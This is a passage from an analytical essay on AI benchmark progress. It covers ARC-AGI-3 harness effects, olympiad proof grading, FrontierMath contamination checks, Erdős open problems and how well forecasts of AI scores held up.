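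The paper's own account makes this conclusion doubtful. According to the paper, the researchers built their harnesses for three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. If so, TR87 was also new to the Duke team, and their harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another. The result also counts against treating the launch scores as proof of a missing ability, because a model that scored 0.50% officially could play at least one game almost perfectly with help managing its memory.

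*DiG-bench* (2026) reports similar evidence from five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but show the player short strings instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level of all five without being told the rules. The text versions were probably easier, partly because they lost some of the spatial logic and because short strings take up far less of a model's memory than frames of 4,096 cells. Still, the result suggests that the model could discover hidden rules by experiment, and that much of its trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came from how the games are presented.

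Chollet partly accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He conceded that different settings make models harder to compare, but thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

### One model, two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was reporting two results for GPT-6 Astra, one with the standard harness and one with a provider adapter. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter adds OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

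| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More inference compute helped a great deal when the model lost its reasoning after every move, but hardly helped when the model kept it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. When both setups solved a game, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

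Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The artefact reading explains a gap of about 37 points for Astra, but not the improvement over earlier models. In the standard harness, the best score for an OpenAI model rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. When the harness retained reasoning and compacted histories, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. The most widely circulated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effect of the harness with the improvement in the model.

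### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

Astra turned what it saw into compact notes. In one game it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything. In another it invented a shorthand for the lengths of several moving parts and listed the changes it would make to them in order. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but found Astra's unusually precise. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar to a lesser extent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

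Notes like these contain a rule that connects the effect of each key with the goal, which the spring models lacked. It's less clear whether the notes caused Astra's success, because ARC Prize didn't test the model without them, and in the adapter the model could also use reasoning that outsiders can't see.

In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script that checked its predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such help.

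ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the models could finish. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do. That would help explain why scores rose so fast, since such a model gets close to full credit on level after level.

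By other measures, Astra was much less efficient than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting actions within a game also leaves out the model's earlier practice, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

### Practice on similar games

Claude Opus 5 and the models that followed it came out after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. A developer could write thousands of similar games. Such games suit reinforcement learning well because software can check whether a player has won a level. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 to explore, infer rules and correct itself in puzzles of this kind. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the test's own games.

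Opus 5's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, where the two models scored 30.2% and 1.5%. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

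Ning says that this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The most suggestive case is the game whose rules Opus 5 stated before acting, when a player has little to go on except the look of the game and past experience. The smaller overall gain is weaker evidence. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency and weights late levels more heavily, so the same improvement could look much bigger there than on a test whose scoring magnifies gains less. A lower score on one game could also be chance.

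The semi-private games raise a stronger objection to a simple version of the coverage reading. ARC Prize designed them to share few mechanics with the public games, so a developer who copied the public games would not have covered the rules of the semi-private ones. Practice could still have taught a general approach: try each key, record what happens, guess the goal, and test the guess. But even if Astra learned this approach from similar games, it applied it to dozens of games it had probably never seen, usually faster than people did. Semi-private games can leak, so Astra may have seen some of them, and the difference between the two sets rests on the designers' own judgment.

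Some models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-3 even though its format is public. ARC Prize lists scores for nine models from October and November 2026, and all of them scored either 6% or lower, or 97% or higher. The table shows seven of the nine, with their scores on the older grid puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
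| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solves four fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores almost zero on the games. Some of the lowest-scoring models are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, which would fit the threshold reading. Anthropic makes both Fable and Haiku, so access to the format can't explain the difference between their scores, though the company may have trained them differently. The harness could also explain part of the gap between the top models and the rest if only the top models used provider adapters.

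The makers of ARC-AGI-3 had taken a view close to the coverage reading in their spring paper, which argued that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and their answers can be checked exactly during training. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet as saying that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

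The gap reopened with the games, as the coverage reading predicts, but closed in about six months, compared with 14 months for ARC-AGI-2. In September ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves, but it did not name a successor benchmark.

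## New competition and research mathematics

Practice on similar games could explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Mathematics offers two other sources of new problems. Competitions publish problems on a known date, so a model released earlier cannot have trained on them. Mathematicians can also write problems and keep them secret, or choose unsolved ones.

### Six olympiad problems in March 2025

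By early 2025, reasoning models were doing very well on AIME. Students who do well on AIME and similar contests can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs instead of numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models on the olympiad's six new problems within hours of the problems' release, and tested five more models later.

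Each model tried every problem four times. All four graders had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for their national team. Two of them independently graded each solution out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
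| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

Problems 1 and 4 were the easiest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points on any of the other four. The best model got full marks on one problem and zero on three others.

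The graders sorted the first error in each failed solution into four kinds: faulty logic, unproved assumptions, a hopeless overall approach and miscalculation. Faulty logic was the most common. Models called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. They often used the same wrong approach in all four attempts at a problem. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models claimed a complete proof every time except in two attempts by o3 on problem 2.

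Some mistakes seem to come from training. Reinforcement learning in mathematics usually rewards a final answer that the model puts in a box, where software can find it. For example, Problem 5 asks for every *k* that makes a certain expression a whole number, and QwQ-32B correctly found that all even numbers qualify, but then rejected that answer and boxed the number 2.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that the models had severe limitations and that substantial advances would be necessary. They also suspected that current reinforcement learning methods might not be enough for rigorous proofs. The scores justify the first conclusion for the models tested. But R1's total rose from 2.0 to 12.6 between its original version and the May update, so the limit had already changed. The update came out after solutions had appeared on public forums, and it may have been trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's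 score is less likely to reflect such training because, according to Petrov and colleagues, it was the only model with a substantial score that was available before the problems were public.

### Official grades and companies' claims

In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's IMO. The olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs and awarded them 35 of 42 points. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, but former medallists recruited by the company graded its proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a paper arguing that the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro could win gold, but that claim also lacked official grading.

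Google's result is the strongest evidence of the three because it combines new problems, full proofs and independent graders. It shows that the weakness Petrov and colleagues found was not a fixed limit. However, the result doesn't separate the effect of Deep Think's extra inference compute from the effect of Google's changes to the training.

A result from the 2026 USAMO supports the same conclusion but is harder to trust. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists only one model, MiniMax M3, with 36 of 42 points. This time two AI models graded the proofs using criteria written by human experts, and the lower of their two scores counted. Petrov and colleagues tested model graders in 2025 and found them unreliable. For example, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. However, none of those model graders gave any model more than 24 points, so leniency alone probably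 doesn't explain a score of 36.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a collection of unpublished problems called FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the hardest part as 50 research-level problems, written by professional mathematicians, that can take experts weeks to solve. Two are public samples, and Epoch tests models on the other 48. The table's scores for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

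| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| May 2026 | Best model | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last two rows are not on the same scale, because Epoch corrected the test in between. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It also corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed five. In total, it corrected or removed 42% of the 350 problems.

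Faulty problems can artificially limit scores. If all 19 faults in Tier 4 had made the software reject correct answers, no model could have scored much above 62%. The real limit was surely higher, since some faults may have been harmless, but at least one did cause correct answers to be rejected. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found an error in its grader in January 2026, regraded earlier answers, and found that some were right. Part of the jump from 48% to 97.6% may therefore come from the corrections. The final score is still clear, since the website systems-analysis.ru counts 43 problems in the revised Tier 4, two of them public, so 97.6% means 40 of the 41 private ones.

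A second concern is that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch's *FrontierMath* acknowledges that OpenAI funded the original collection. If training on the accessible problems explained the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those than on the withheld ones, but they did worse.

| Model | 28 problems OpenAI could see | 20 problems Epoch held back |
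|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 25% | 55% |

The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't rule out a small benefit from access. GPT-6 Astra's score leaves less room for doubt, because it missed only one problem overall. Even if all seven removed problems came from the 20 that Epoch had held back, 13 of those remained, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. As with ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, the protection isn't perfect, but the company doesn't receive the answers.

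GPT-5's repeated attempts at FrontierMath suggested a limit that a newer model later passed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, across 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems in the easier tiers at least once. Other models had solved all but one of those problems, so the extra runs were adding very little. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 50% of the problems in these tiers in a single evaluation. The GPT-5 result was good evidence of how far that model could get with more inference compute, but it did not reliably indicate how well its successors would do.

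FrontierMath also checks only the final answer. Petrov and colleagues point out that a model can reach a correct answer through seriously flawed reasoning, for example by guessing a general rule from small cases. That shortcut earned no points on the olympiad, which graded proofs. Astra's score of 97.6% therefore shows that it can find the answers to very hard questions, but not that it could have proved them correct.

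### Open problems with checked proofs

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models' proofs on problems that had no known solution. The problems come from the hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom picked the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult as of August 2026, which gave 68 statements to prove or disprove. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

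Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Taken alone, the difference between two and zero is weak evidence that Astra is better. A model with a 3% chance on each problem would score zero about one time in eight. Further attempts show that luck had little to do with Astra's two successes, since it solved one of those problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. Astra also solved three more problems in these further attempts, some of which had larger budgets. It failed on the rest, including 56 problems on which it made 172 attempts in total.

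The format probably makes the scores too low. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses a theorem that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the extreme example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had earlier settled in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The budget limit also kept a third problem from counting, because Astra spent $405 solving it during the main run.

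The low score soon began to look less like a limit. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including 12 that Astra had not solved in Epoch's tests two months earlier. Many of the 17 solutions appeared in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The later solutions did not come from attempts under Epoch's fixed budget, so they don't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures.

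### New answers from known methods

These results are strong evidence against simple retrieval. Results on altered school arithmetic problems were open to dispute because the original problems were public, but nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems by August 2026. As of late October, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch had tested was June, so Astra can't have copied its proofs from its training data.

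It could still have built them from familiar parts. One of the extra solutions proves the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962 and concerns trees, or connected networks without loops. The conjecture is that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links must contain every tree with *k* points, provided that *n* is at least *k*.

Astra's proof counts one collection in two ways. Take a network with *m* links, list its points in some order, and mark a later point that has a link to the first. There are 2*m* ways to choose the first point and the marked one, and (*n* − 1)! ways to arrange everything after the first point, which gives 2*m*(*n* − 1)! possibilities. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing, there can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*! possibilities. So

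2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!,

and dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more links than that must therefore contain every such tree.

The proof combines two standard techniques, counting in two ways and induction, and Adamczewski and Bloom call it surprisingly short. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades without finding this combination. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell such a change from a new idea. They say people have not yet properly digested these proofs.

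Astra found three apparently distinct proofs for another problem, which concerns the prime numbers that divide the sums of pairs from a set. The set 1, 2, 4, for example, has the sums 3, 5 and 6, whose prime divisors are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that for a set of *n* numbers, the count of these primes grows at least as fast as log *n*. Astra's best proof raised this lower bound to the square root of *n*. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the bound rises from about 14 to 1,000. Three different arguments for a result that nobody had published are harder to explain as retrieval from an obscure paper than one argument would be.

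A milder form of retrieval helps models with research problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that models are very good at finding obscure references. Expert graders in that test accepted proofs whose flaws looked minor and easy to fix. Much of mathematicians' own work is finding the right old theorem and seeing that it applies, so a solution that relies on this kind of retrieval can still have value.

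Any full solution to an open problem is new. Koplow and colleagues' stricter standard also requires a new way of breaking the problem down, and checking this against the literature may take experts months. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the coverage reading, in which models need familiar methods but can combine them into proofs that no person had found.

### Forecasts made while scores were low

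Forecasters predicted results on several of these tests while models were still failing them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions from AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. The table adds later forecasts from the institute's expert panel and a survey by the website AI Digest. A percentage marked "chance" is the probability that forecasters gave to the actual outcome. The others are predicted scores.

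| Forecast | Forecasters | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | Experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | Superforecasters, 2022 | 9.3% chance | Happened |
| Score reached on MATH | Experts, 2022 | 21.4% chance | Happened |
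| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by 2030 | Median expert, 2025 | 75% | 50% by spring 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by 2030 | Median member of the public, 2025 | 50% | 50% by spring 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Median expert, late 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | Median expert, late 2025 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |

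*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives expert and public predictions of FrontierMath scores for 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached the public's predicted score about four years early. The experts' predicted score has very likely been reached early too, given Astra's near-perfect score on the harder Tier 4.

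The most striking forecasting miss concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to reach 33% on its hard section by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that at the time of the survey the four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total.

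That detail suggests that counting the problems solved by at least one model gives a better forecast than the best single score. Three of the 15 problems had been solved, or 20%, and the next leading model scored 33%. Before GPT-5.2 Pro was tested on Tier 4, the best model had scored 19%, but 13 of the 48 problems, or 27%, had been solved by at least one model. GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31%. Two cases are few, but the method resembles statistical prediction from smaller models, which also uses successes too rare to show in an ordinary score.

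Forecasters did not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the AI Digest survey, whose 421 respondents made the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened, though it soon rose to 24% with o3. They also predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but the best model reached 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch attributes this last error partly to some respondents' focus on the difficulty of the tasks instead of the trend.

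The AI Digest respondents were unusual, since half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and they had to forecast only about a year ahead. Their results therefore don't show that optimists are always better forecasters. The errors do show that informed people often read a low score as a sign that progress will be slow, when it mainly shows how hard the test is for current models. In the 2022 tournament, extending past trends did at least as well as individual forecasters, although many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, such as energy costs.

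### How the choice of problems shapes the curve

Test makers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass. New benchmarks therefore start near zero partly because their makers chose them for difficulty, and from there scores can only stay the same or rise.

Suppose a model always solves 400 of 1,000 problems, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the remaining 400. A test maker runs the model once and keeps the roughly 500 problems it fails. By construction, the model's score on this new test is zero. If the model takes the test again, it will solve about 50 of the problems by chance and score about 10%, although it has not changed.

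The selection also makes both the early failure and any real progress look larger than they are across all the problems. If a better model reliably solves 750 of the original 1,000 problems, including all those the first model solved, it scores 75% on the full set, compared with the first model's 50%. On the selected test, it scores 50%, compared with the first model's zero.

Bloom's set has a related bias, because he chose only open problems and so excluded any that AI had already solved. He estimated that AI systems had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Adding those to Astra's two would raise the share solved from 3% to between 7% and 10%, though the earlier solutions did not have to meet Epoch's budget.

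Selection can explain a low starting score and some of the early gains, but not a score of 97.6%. If Tier 4 had contained many problems that such models couldn't solve, the scores would have levelled off well before that. This bias affects olympiads least, because examiners write the problems for students and don't discard those that a model can solve. The rise from 12.6 points on the 2025 USAMO to an official 35 at the IMO is therefore especially informative, even though the two exams differ. But companies know what olympiad problems look like and can train on decades of them, so the rise could reflect better reasoning, better preparation for the exam, or both.
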